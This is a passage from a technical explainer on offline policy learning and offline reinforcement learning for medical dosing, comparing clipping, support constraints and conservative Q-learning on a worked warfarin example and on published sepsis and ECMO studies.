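min{M, π(t | x) / f(t, x)}

where π(t | x) is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment and M is a chosen maximum. A smaller M reduces variance but adds bias.

In the 500-patient example, the policy of giving everyone 10 mg puts a weight of 250 on each of two patients. Clipping the weights at M = 50 lowers its estimated value from 70 to 14. The estimate for 8 mg falls from 66 to 52.8, while that for 6 mg stays at 63 because its weights are only 3.3. Clipping therefore selects the right dose here, but by making the estimate for 10 mg far too low.

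The direction of the bias depends on where zero falls on the outcome scale. If an analyst subtracts 100 from every outcome, the unclipped estimates for 6 mg and 10 mg become −37 and −30. Clipping raises the 10 mg estimate to −6, which makes that dose look even better. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale their losses to lie between −1 and 0. Without this step, a policy that avoided every recorded choice could get a perfect score.

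Their full method also adds a penalty for variance, so it is an early form of pessimism:

estimated loss + λ · √(variance of the weighted losses / n)

They tested it on four datasets in which a program assigns several labels to each item, such as a news article. The variance penalty produced a statistically significant improvement on all four. It reduced the average number of wrong labels from 2.81 to 2.20 on one dataset, but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on another. Bertsimas and McCord, however, found that the method always performed poorly in their warfarin simulation, even with the true treatment probabilities. They suspected that the range of candidate policies was too large.

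Neither clipping nor a variance penalty can correct for treatments that nobody received. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) explains that reweighting in effect gives such treatments an outcome of zero, which is the best possible score if outcomes range from −1 to 0. In the paper's example, a policy with a true value of −0.7 uses untried treatments 60% of the time. Its estimated value can be as high as −0.1, the true value of a much better policy, and more data from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

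Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, choose the threshold by formula. Their estimator is doubly robust, except that it leaves out the reweighted correction and relies on the outcome model alone for any patient whose weight exceeds a threshold τ. For each policy, they choose the τ that minimises

(share of patients with weights above τ)² + (2/n²) × (sum of the squared weights up to τ)

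The sum includes only patients who received the treatment the policy recommends. The first part represents the bias from relying on the model, and the second the variance from large weights.

The correction can make an estimate more accurate, but it does not penalise uncertainty. If the outcome model for the 500 patients uses the column of observed means as its predictions, the estimate for 10 mg is 70 with or without the correction, so a learner that maximises the estimate would still choose 10 mg. The regret bound that Liu, Qin and colleagues prove therefore depends on the worst-estimated policy, and they still assume overlap and known treatment probabilities.

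They also tested the method on a randomised trial that offered farmers information sessions about insurance. The policy learned with clipping had an estimated profit of 46.71 yuan per household, compared with 46.12 for the doubly robust method without clipping and 38.87 for plain reweighting. The gain from clipping was only about 1%, measured on a single split of 4,715 households into training and test sets.

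### Where a penalty and a boundary disagree

A minimum of 30 patients and a penalty of 1.64 standard errors both lead to a dose of 6 mg in the original example. With small changes to the example, the two rules lead to different doses.

| Change to the example | Minimum of 30 patients | Penalty of 1.64 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 mg | 6 mg |
| Observed mean at 8 mg is 75 instead of 66 | 6 mg | 8 mg |
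| 30 patients took 8 mg instead of 8 | 8 mg | 6 mg |
| A straight line replaces the separate means | 6 mg | 10 mg |

If the observed mean at 8 mg is 75, its lower bound is 63.4, which is high enough to rank above 6 mg despite the small sample. If 8 mg instead has 30 patients and a mean of 66, it meets the minimum, and the boundary makes no adjustment for the remaining uncertainty. The penalty still lowers its estimate to 60.0, just below the 60.3 for 6 mg. In the last case, the boundary limits the damage from a badly shaped model because it depends on the number of patients rather than the model's standard error.

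The penalty is a compromise between unrestricted choice and a strict minimum, as the average regret over many datasets shows:

| True mean at 8 mg | No restriction | Minimum of 30 patients | Penalty of 1.64 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 72 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.6 |

If these are the only possibilities, the penalty has the lowest average regret when the chance of the second is between about 8% and 58%. But when the true mean is 58, the penalty selects 8 or 10 mg in about 3% of datasets, whereas the minimum never does.

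Sachdeva and colleagues criticise strict boundaries for excluding an option even when there are many records of similar options for similar patients. They recommend a third approach, which limits how often a policy as a whole may choose unsupported options. This worked well in their experiments, but in medicine it would allow a few patients to receive untested doses.

An analyst who uses a boundary has to choose a measure of support and a cut-off. A penalty requires a multiplier, an estimate of the noise and, for continuous doses, a limit on how quickly outcomes change. The noise is hard to estimate for rare doses. If the two patients on 10 mg had outcomes of 69 and 71, a standard error based on those two alone would be 1 point, and the lower bound would be 68.4. Bertsimas and McCord avoid relying on so few patients by assuming that the noise is the same for every patient and dose.

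Choosing the multiplier by estimated value can undo the penalty, just as it can undo a cut-off. Bertsimas and McCord trained a separate random forest on held-out patients to fill in the missing outcomes, then chose penalties that balanced prediction error against predicted cost. That forest can also be wrong where data are sparse. In their warfarin simulation, every combination they tried except one extreme setting did better than no penalty, so the exact values mattered little.

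## Repeated dosing decisions and offline reinforcement learning

A patient on warfarin has regular INR tests, and each result prompts another dosing decision. Today's dose affects the next result, so each dose has to be chosen with the patient's later condition in mind. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records to learn a policy for such sequences of decisions. Poor support does more damage here than in one-off dosing, because an error in the estimated value of one dose carries over into the estimates for earlier doses.

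### States, actions, rewards and the Bellman update

The state s is the patient information available at a decision, such as the latest INR and the current dose. The action a is the new dose. The reward r scores the period until the next decision, for example by whether the INR stayed in range. The aim is to maximise the total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away counts for 82% of its value.

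This framework is called a Markov decision process. It assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, an assumption that hospital records may not satisfy.

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from giving dose a in state s and choosing the best doses afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Each record contains a patient's state, a dose, a reward and the next state, s′. A learner can therefore start with a rough guess for Q, calculate the right-hand side for every record, fit a model to the results and repeat. This procedure is called fitted Q-iteration, and each round carries information one decision further back.

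The weak point is the maximum, which covers every possible dose in the next state, including doses that nobody in that state received.

### How an overestimate spreads to earlier decisions

Suppose treatment takes two visits and only the final outcome counts, without discounting. At the first visit, clinicians start 500 patients on a low dose and 500 on a high dose. At the second visit, the low-start patients are the 500 in the running example. The high-start patients all stay on their dose, and their observed mean outcome equals the true mean of 66.

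| First decision | Estimated value | True value with the best second dose | True value with the learner's second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | 70 | 64 | 50 |
| High start | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The Bellman update gives the low start a value of 70, the highest observed mean at the second visit. The learner therefore starts patients low and then gives them 10 mg, which produces an average outcome of 50 instead of 66. Checking support at the first visit would not reveal the problem, because each start had 500 patients. Requiring 30 patients per dose at the second visit lowers the estimate for the low start to 63, and the learner then chooses the high start.

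A dose that nobody took can cause a larger error. The straight line fitted earlier to these 500 patients predicts an outcome of 80 at 12 mg, and the update would pass that prediction back to the first visit.

Errors also accumulate over long treatments. Suppose there are 20 decisions, each among five equally good doses whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1 point. Using the highest estimate at each decision overstates the value by about 1.16 points on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, these errors make the estimated value at the first decision about 21 points too high on average.

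Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term "extrapolation error" for errors caused by unfamiliar actions. They trained a standard algorithm on recorded movements of a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was collected. The other performed much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the algorithm soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

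An offline learner can't try an overestimated action and see the disappointing result, so the error remains.

### Three ways to restrict the choice of action

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three common restrictions:

- A **density constraint** keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's.
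- A **support constraint** allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold, however often the learned policy uses it.
- A **sample constraint** allows only actions that the dataset records for the state in question.

Density constraints often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies have identical probabilities:

KL = Σₐ π(a) · ln[ π(a) / f(a) ]

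Here π is the learned policy and f is the behaviour policy. The table shows the results of maximising the observed mean outcome under each restriction in the 500-patient example.

| Restriction | Limit | Resulting policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | KL of at most 0.5 | 53% on 6 mg, 31% on 4 mg, about 8% each on 8 and 10 mg | about 61 |
| Support | Probability above 5% | Everyone on 6 mg | 64 |
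| Sample | At least one record | Everyone on 10 mg | 50 |

The density constraint limits the policy's overall departure from usual care but doesn't exclude any particular rare dose. It rules out giving everyone 6 mg, which has a KL divergence of 1.2 from usual care, even though 150 patients took that dose, but it allows the policy to give 10 mg about 20 times as often as clinicians did.

Mao and colleagues prove that a density constraint also limits how far a policy can improve on the behaviour policy. If clinicians mostly chose badly, the learned policy may remain poor even when the records include the best treatment. A support constraint avoids this limit but requires an accurate model of clinicians' choices. The sample constraint needs no such model, but it can't recommend 5 mg if the records contain only 4 and 6 mg. As the table shows, if the learner picks the dose with the highest estimated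 value, the sample constraint also doesn't prevent it from choosing one that only two patients received and happened to do well on.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which Mao and colleagues classify as a support constraint. Its simplest form changes the Bellman update only by restricting the maximum to actions recorded in the next state. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state and the records contain complete sequences, this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Patients do not respond so predictably, so the guarantee doesn't apply in medicine.

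With continuous states and actions, exact matches are too rare for this rule. The practical version therefore trains a generative model to propose n actions like those in the records. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and the method chooses the resulting action with the highest estimated value. To estimate values, the method trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises uncertain future states. The method imitates the behaviour policy when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

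The number of proposals therefore determines how strict the restriction is. If the generative model reproduced the clinicians' mix in the 500-patient example, ten proposals would include 10 mg about 4% of the time, and 100 proposals would include it 33% of the time. Whenever 10 mg was proposed, it would be chosen because of its high observed mean.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, only their method matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted the method to a fixed list of actions, which would suit doses sorted into levels. On several Atari games, the adapted version outperformed the other algorithms tested, while existing methods did worse than the policy that had produced the data.

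More recent methods build the support constraint into the policy. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that maps points in a simple region to actions. The policy chooses a point in that region, and if the flow is accurate, any point it chooses produces an action similar to those in the data.

However, restricting the policy to supported actions was not enough. In a simple navigation task, an agent restricted this way got stuck at a wall because the value estimates had a false peak there. Rewarding the policy for varying its actions smoothed the estimates and solved the problem. Across 40 benchmark tasks, LASER outperformed the other methods tested, using the same method-specific settings throughout. A dosing policy trained this way would give similar patients somewhat different doses, which a hospital might not accept.

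### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left every action available but changed how the model learns values. Training minimises

α · ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_f[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · (squared Bellman error)

The first average uses actions from a distribution μ, usually based on the policy being learned, and the second uses actions from the records. Training therefore lowers the values of actions that are likely under the policy and raises the values of actions clinicians took. The constant α sets the strength of this effect.

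For a single decision with a separate value for each dose, the solution is

Q(a) = observed mean − α · ( μ(a) / f(a) − 1 )

If α = 1 and μ gives each of the five doses a probability of 0.2, the results for the 500 patients are as follows.

| Daily dose | Observed mean | Share of patients | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 51 | 0.2 | 51.0 |
| 4 mg | 60 | 0.48 | 60.6 |
| 6 mg | 63 | 0.3 | 63.3 |
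| 8 mg | 66 | 0.016 | 54.5 |
| 10 mg | 70 | 0.004 | 21.0 |

The learner chooses 6 mg, as it would for any α between about 0.25 and 12. Its value for 4 mg is slightly above the true mean of 60, so the method does not give a lower bound for every dose. But Kumar and colleagues prove that the average value under the learned policy is a lower bound if μ matches that policy and α is large enough. The α needed falls as the dataset grows.

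Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the method's distortion of values for well-supported actions. They estimate the density of each action with a flow and multiply the penalty by

max(0, 1 − density/ε)

The penalty is zero for actions with a density of at least ε and grows as the density falls below ε. With probabilities instead of densities and ε = 0.05, the penalty would lower only the values for 8 and 10 mg, leaving those for 2, 4 and 6 mg at their observed means.

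The choice of threshold, ε, again matters a lot. One of the two rules Chae and colleagues suggest sets ε at the lowest density of any recorded action. In the example, that would be 0.004, so 10 mg would have no penalty. The rule protects only against doses that nobody took, so a dose that a few patients took can still be recommended.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents a method that avoids estimating the value of any unrecorded action during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method in three steps: learn a value V(s) for each state, use it to update Q, and extract a policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions.

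The value V(s) replaces the maximum in the Bellman update. It is an expectile, a kind of average that can give more weight to values above it than below it. The method finds V(s) by minimising squared errors, with weight τ on actions better than V(s) and 1 − τ on worse ones, where τ is between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among recorded actions.

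In the 500-patient example, the expectile of the observed means is 59.2 at τ = 0.5, 62.1 at τ = 0.9 and 64.2 at τ = 0.99. At τ = 0.9, the two patients on 10 mg hardly affect it. In the two-visit example, the low start would then have a value of 62.1, and the learner would correctly choose the high start. Rarely tried doses have little influence because the expectile counts each dose in proportion to how many patients took it, but this protection disappears as τ approaches 1.

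Learning V and Q separately keeps lucky outcomes from making a dose look better than it is. The Q update averages the outcomes that follow a given dose, and the expectile then compares these averages across doses. Taking the 0.9 expectile of individual patients' outcomes instead would give about 77 if outcomes were normally distributed, which is higher than the mean at any dose.

In the final step, the policy imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(b · (Q − V)), where a larger b favours higher-valued actions more strongly. This weighting imposes an implicit density constraint. With b = 0.34, the policy is the same mix of doses as in the density row of the earlier table, which gives 10 mg to about 8% of patients. The final policy can therefore still choose rarely recorded doses, even though training avoids unrecorded ones.

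Mao and colleagues relax the sample constraint by also allowing actions near a recorded one. The permitted distance is larger around actions that did badly than around those that did well, so the method searches further for alternatives to poor choices. A dosing policy could then choose 5 mg when the records contain only 4 and 6 mg. But one patient is enough to make a dose and nearby doses available, and a single bad result at a high dose would widen the search, including to still higher doses.

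### Comparing the methods

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on 15 datasets of simulated robots walking or running and six in which a robot finds its way through a maze. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Method | Restriction | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| SPOT, a later method | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
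| Conservative Q-learning | Density | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | Near recorded actions | 79.6 | 73.6 |

The differences were largest on the maze tasks, which require the learner to combine parts of different recorded routes. The medical equivalent would be to combine the first weeks of one patient's treatment with the later weeks of another's. The two methods with support constraints also had very different scores, so the kind of restriction does not by itself determine performance. None of these results measures safety for patients, since they come from robot simulations, which researchers can run to find a policy's true score.

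Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, show that support constraints, density constraints and weighted imitation can be settings of one formula. Their best policy has probabilities proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) · f(a | s)^(λ/α)

Here α controls how varied the actions are. If λ = 0, the behaviour policy only determines which actions are available. At λ = α, the formula gives a density constraint, and as λ grows further, the learned policy approaches imitation of the behaviour policy. Training adjusts λ automatically, so an analyst doesn't have to choose the form of restriction in advance.

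However, the constraint applies to an average over all states, so a policy could meet it while giving a small group of patients almost untested doses. For example, if 95% of patients receive a dose that clinicians gave half the time, and 5% receive one that clinicians gave once in 1,000 cases, the average log-probability is the same as if every patient received a dose that clinicians gave 37% of the time.

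### Keeping usual care for rare actions

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the restriction to each state-action pair separately, using the rule described earlier for children on ECMO. In each state, actions with too few records keep their probability under the existing policy, called the baseline, and the remaining probability goes to the supported action with the highest estimated value.

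As shown earlier, 98% of the 500 patients move to 6 mg when the minimum is 30, and the true value rises from 59.1 to 63.8.

The Bellman update uses the same mix instead of the maximum:

value of next state = Σ_rare f(a) · Q(a) + (1 − Σ_rare f(a)) · max_supported Q(a)

In the two-visit example, this gives the low start a value of 63.1, and the learner chooses the high start. The estimate for 10 mg is 20 points too high, but the error adds only 0.08 points to the low start's value because clinicians gave 10 mg to 0.4% of patients.

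A variant can reduce the probability of a rare action but never increase it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this variant assigns zero probability to rare actions that appear worse than the current policy. If the observed mean at 10 mg were 40 instead of 70, the original method would still give that dose to 0.4% of patients, while the variant would give it to none.

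Laroche and colleagues prove that their original method is, with high probability, at least approximately as good as the baseline, but the proof requires very large minimum counts. In their first test, a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, their formula requires about 8 million records of each move in each square for a 95% guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the best policy's value. Their experiments used minimums such as 5, 10 and 20, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results they observed.

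The researchers repeated each test 100,000 times and looked at the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets, because the baseline seldom took some actions. In the grid test, the variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs. In another test, where the baseline was bad and highly random, unrestricted learning did better, and the restricted methods were too cautious with small datasets.

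The variant has no safety guarantee, but it usually outperformed the original. Its advantage disappeared when the data came from random actions, since it benefits from a baseline that tends to avoid bad ones. Both versions assume that the analyst knows the baseline policy, but a hospital would have to estimate its clinicians' probabilities of choosing each dose from the same records.

### Children on ECMO

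*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* applies this method to records of 78 children with an average age of 4.7 years. The records cover more than 6,000 hours in total, an average of 80 hours per child.

Every hour, the policy decides whether to increase, decrease or keep each of four settings: blood flow, the machine's oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward rises when measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and blood oxygen move towards target ranges that physicians set. It also rises when a child recovers, and falls when a child has a new or continuing brain injury.

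To measure support, the researchers sorted the children's hourly states into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians made each choice in each cluster. They tried minimum counts of 5, 10 and 15. They compared the results with unrestricted fitted Q-iteration and with a model that imitates clinicians, using records from children held out of the training data.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians | Balance score |
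|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Minimum of 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Minimum of 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Minimum of 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With a minimum of 5, the policy's most likely choice differed from the clinician's in 20% of decisions, down from 68%. Its estimated value was 1.28 points higher than imitation's, about a third of the unrestricted policy's gain over imitation. That larger gain may be inflated, because the values come from fitted Q-evaluation, a model-based estimate that can also be wrong for rare choices.

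The balance score combines estimated value and agreement after rescaling both by the highest and lowest results in the comparison. Adding another policy could therefore change the scores, and a 0.02 difference in score between minimums is weak evidence for preferring a minimum of 5.

The counts also provide less support than they appear to. They count hours, so five consecutive hours from one child could meet the minimum. Each test used only two-thirds of the records for training, or about 42 hours per cluster. The method also learns each setting separately, so each of four changes could have enough records even if no clinician ever made all four together.

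### Why agreement with clinicians is weak evidence of safety

Clinicians left the ECMO settings unchanged in most hours. If they changed a setting in 6% of hours, a policy that never changed anything would have a disagreement rate of 0.06, as low as the imitation model's, even though it would miss every change a child needed. The disagreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, whether the adjustment is harmless or life-threatening.

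A policy can also agree with clinicians because it repeats their mistakes. In the 500-patient example, giving everyone 6 mg leads to better outcomes than giving everyone 4 mg, even though it agrees with only 30% of past decisions, compared with 48% for 4 mg.

Agreement is also measured in states that patients reached under clinicians' care. If a policy makes one unusual change, the child's next state may be unlike any in the records, and the policy's agreement with clinicians elsewhere is no evidence of what it would do there. The ECMO researchers state that neither estimated value nor agreement establishes that a policy is safe or beneficial.

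### Restricting policy search to eligible actions

Another approach searches directly for the policy with the best reweighted outcomes, without using the Bellman update. For each decision, it computes the ratio of the new policy's probability of the recorded action to the clinicians' probability of that action. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios. This method doesn't require the state to contain everything relevant about the past, but a policy can get a high estimate by assigning low probability to the actions recorded for sick patients, which gives their outcomes little weight.

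Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill, with an average outcome of 80, and half are severely ill, with an average outcome of 40. A policy that keeps everyone on their recorded treatment has a value of 60. Another policy keeps the mildly ill on their recorded treatment but gives the severely ill a dose that nobody like them received. The severely ill patients' records then have zero weight. If the estimator divides by the sum of the weights, as many do to reduce variance, the second policy's estimated value is 80, even if the untried dose is harmful.

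*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) identified this problem and showed that testing on separate patients doesn't reliably solve it, because the same policy can avoid the sick patients in the second group too. The paper's solution allows an action only if somebody in a similar recorded state received it. For severely ill patients, the policy must then choose among treatments that such patients received, so it has to take some account of their outcomes.

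They tested this on a brain tumour simulator that covered 30 months of possible chemotherapy. The simulated clinicians followed a nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy an algorithm found by interacting with the simulator scores 100.

| Method | State omits relevant information | State is complete |
|---|---|---|
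| Eligible actions | 95.9 | 89.5 |
| Minimum probability under usual care | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Variance penalty only | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 13.6 | 82.7 |
| Joint-density threshold of Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) | 19.6 | 100.0 |
| Nine-month schedule | 68.1 | 68.1 |

The two methods based on the Bellman update did well when the state was complete but failed badly when it was not. Hospital records often omit relevant history, so restricting the actions may not be enough to make these methods reliable.

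The researchers also used records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 25 possible actions and up to 20 decisions per patient. On the test patients, the eligible-action policy had an estimated value of 92.3, compared with 81.1 for clinicians. Its effective sample size, a measure of how many records the weighted estimate relies on, was 437 out of 2,995, compared with 207 to 298 for the other learned policies. The estimate depends on there being no hidden confounding and on the researchers having accurately estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each action.

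A dose is eligible if at least one similar patient received it, so both 8 and 10 mg would be eligible in the 500-patient example. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the rule with a variance penalty. Which patients count as similar also depends on the distance measure chosen.

### Support must hold along the whole course of treatment

A policy for one-off dosing can change a patient's dose but not which patients arrive, whereas a policy for repeated dosing also changes the states that patients reach later. Kumar and colleagues point out that training uses only recorded states, but the trained policy may lead patients into unfamiliar ones.

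Suppose clinicians raise the dose at 30% of visits, independently of earlier changes. A policy that raises it at every visit makes a common choice each time, but only about 2 in 10,000 patients would have had seven increases in a row. The policy therefore soon brings patients to a dose and condition with almost no records. A check on the probability of each dose change given the patient's current state could miss this, because if one of those two patients then had another increase, the estimated probability of an increase in that state would be 50%.

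A minimum count in each state would detect the gap only after the patient had reached it. Usual care is a doubtful fallback there, because the records contain only two examples of what clinicians do. The policy has to avoid such states earlier, which is why Fujimoto and colleagues want it to choose familiar actions that also lead to familiar states.

The support needed to evaluate a whole course of treatment depends on the method. Reweighting needs patients whose entire sequence of doses is compatible with the new policy. If the policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and clinicians' choices match it 90% of the time, independently at each decision, only 12% of patients match it through all 20 decisions. At 50% agreement, about one in a million do. The Bellman update can combine parts of different patients' treatments, so it needs enough records only at each state the policy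 reaches. It can therefore recommend a course that no patient followed from start to finish, and its estimate for that course is reliable only if the recorded state captures everything about earlier treatment that still affects outcomes.

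## What studies on patient records have shown

Several research teams have trained dosing policies on hospital records, and most estimate that their policies would have produced better results than the clinicians achieved. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way, without treating anyone with the policy. Like learning, this evaluation needs overlap, because records contain little evidence about a policy that clinicians seldom followed.

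### How many patients an estimate relies on

In reinforcement learning, reweighting patients is called importance sampling. For a course of treatment with several decisions, patient i's weight is the product of probability ratios described earlier:

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / f(aₜ | sₜ)

If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the weighted version of the estimate is

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

In the 500-patient example, the policy "always 6 mg" matches the 150 patients who took 6 mg, and its estimated value is their average outcome, 63. The policy "always 10 mg" matches two patients and has an estimated value of 70, so it ranks higher if only the estimates are compared.

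The effective sample size shows how little evidence there is for the second estimate:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 150 for "always 6 mg" and 2 for "always 10 mg". The formula is most useful when the weights are unequal. Suppose a policy randomly gives half of the patients 6 mg and the other half 10 mg. All 152 patients who received those doses now count, but each patient on 10 mg has a weight of 125 and each patient on 6 mg has a weight of 1.7. The effective sample size is about 8, so the estimate is roughly as imprecise as a plain average of eight patients.

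Fitted Q-evaluation uses a model instead of weights. It works like fitted Q-iteration, but the maximum over all actions is replaced by the action that the policy would choose. Each round fits a new model, f, by minimising the average over all records of

[ r + γ · Qₖ(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a) ]²

The fitted model becomes Qₖ₊₁, and after enough rounds the analyst averages its predictions for the policy's first decisions. Every record contributes, so the estimate usually varies less than an importance sampling estimate. However, the model has to predict a value for π(s′) even if no patient in a similar state received that dose.

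With a single decision, fitted Q-evaluation is the same as the plug-in method. If the model is the straight line fitted earlier to the 500 patients, it estimates the value of "always 10 mg" at about 75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68 to 81. The true value is 50. Importance sampling also gives too high an estimate, 70, but its interval of about 42 to 98 includes the true value and is wide enough to show the analyst that the estimate is poor.

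### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known early study is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Their policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They sorted patients' conditions into groups and gave a reward of 100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the policy had a higher value than the clinicians' treatment. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, although this could be because patients who were easier to treat were more likely to receive those doses.

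Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, name Gottesman and colleagues (2018) and Jeter and colleagues (2019) among the critics of such work. They also changed the AI Clinician's data before using it. The original dataset treated measurements on either side of a gap in a patient's records as consecutive, so they removed patients with gaps. They removed a variable for the fluid given in each four-hour period, because the fluid was part of the action the policy was supposed to choose. They also replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital, which is more closely linked to the treatment.

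Luo and colleagues then ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on these sepsis records. The experiments included simple policies that no doctor would follow, such as choosing treatments at random. The table shows some results for a reward based on an early-warning score and death, where values closer to zero are better. The last column measures agreement with clinicians on a scale from 0 to 1.

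| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning (unrestricted) | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |
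| Never any drug | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |

Random treatment had better estimates than all three restricted learning methods on both measures. Giving every patient the maximum dose of both treatments came second on the doubly robust measure. The two policies with the best doubly robust estimates hardly ever agreed with clinicians, so these estimates depended mostly on the outcome model's predictions for rare treatments.

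The imitation policy copies clinicians, so its value should be close to the average reward in the records, which was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gives a close estimate of −4.22, but the doubly robust estimate of −0.36 is far too high. Double robustness doesn't help much if both the outcome model and the treatment probabilities are poor.

### Following clinicians' most common choice

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, tested a much simpler approach. They used decision trees to group patients by how clinicians treated them, then recommended the most common treatment in each group. Another version picked the treatment with the best average outcome from the two or three most common, which is a simple form of support constraint.

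They compared these policies with learned ones on 11,482 patients with sepsis, using up to 24 hours of records in four-hour steps. Survivors scored 100 and patients who died scored −100. The table gives averages over 50 random divisions of the data, each with 2,297 test patients.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
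| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Better of the two most common treatments | 80.7 | 15.5 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common, in clinicians' proportions | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |

A value of 71.6 corresponds to a mortality of about 14%, and 97.9 to about 1%. The estimate in the first row is implausible, because it would mean that doctors could prevent more than nine in ten deaths by choosing fluids and vasopressors at random. Its effective sample size was only 1.6, so a couple of patients dominated the estimate, and they usually survived because most patients did.

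The restricted learning methods had larger effective sample sizes than unrestricted deep Q-learning, but still fewer than 20 patients out of 2,297. Even a policy that chose only between the two most common treatments had an effective sample size of just 15.5. Few patients' treatment matches a policy at every decision, even if each of the policy's choices is common. Restricting individual doses to well-supported ones therefore doesn't ensure that anyone can evaluate the resulting policy.

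The policy of always giving the most common treatment had a more reliable estimate, but its advantage over clinicians was small. The middle half of its 50 estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the clinicians' 71.6.

The advantage was clearer in a second dataset of 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, whose treatments fell into eight groups. Choosing the most common treatment lowered the estimated disease activity score by about 1.8 points per visit, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. The effective sample size for this policy was 406 out of about 779, compared with 3.0 to 7.3 for the learned policies. Patients who received unusual drugs may have been harder to treat in ways the records don't show, which would make the common choice look better than it is. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such confounding.

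### Departing from usual care only where it seems to matter

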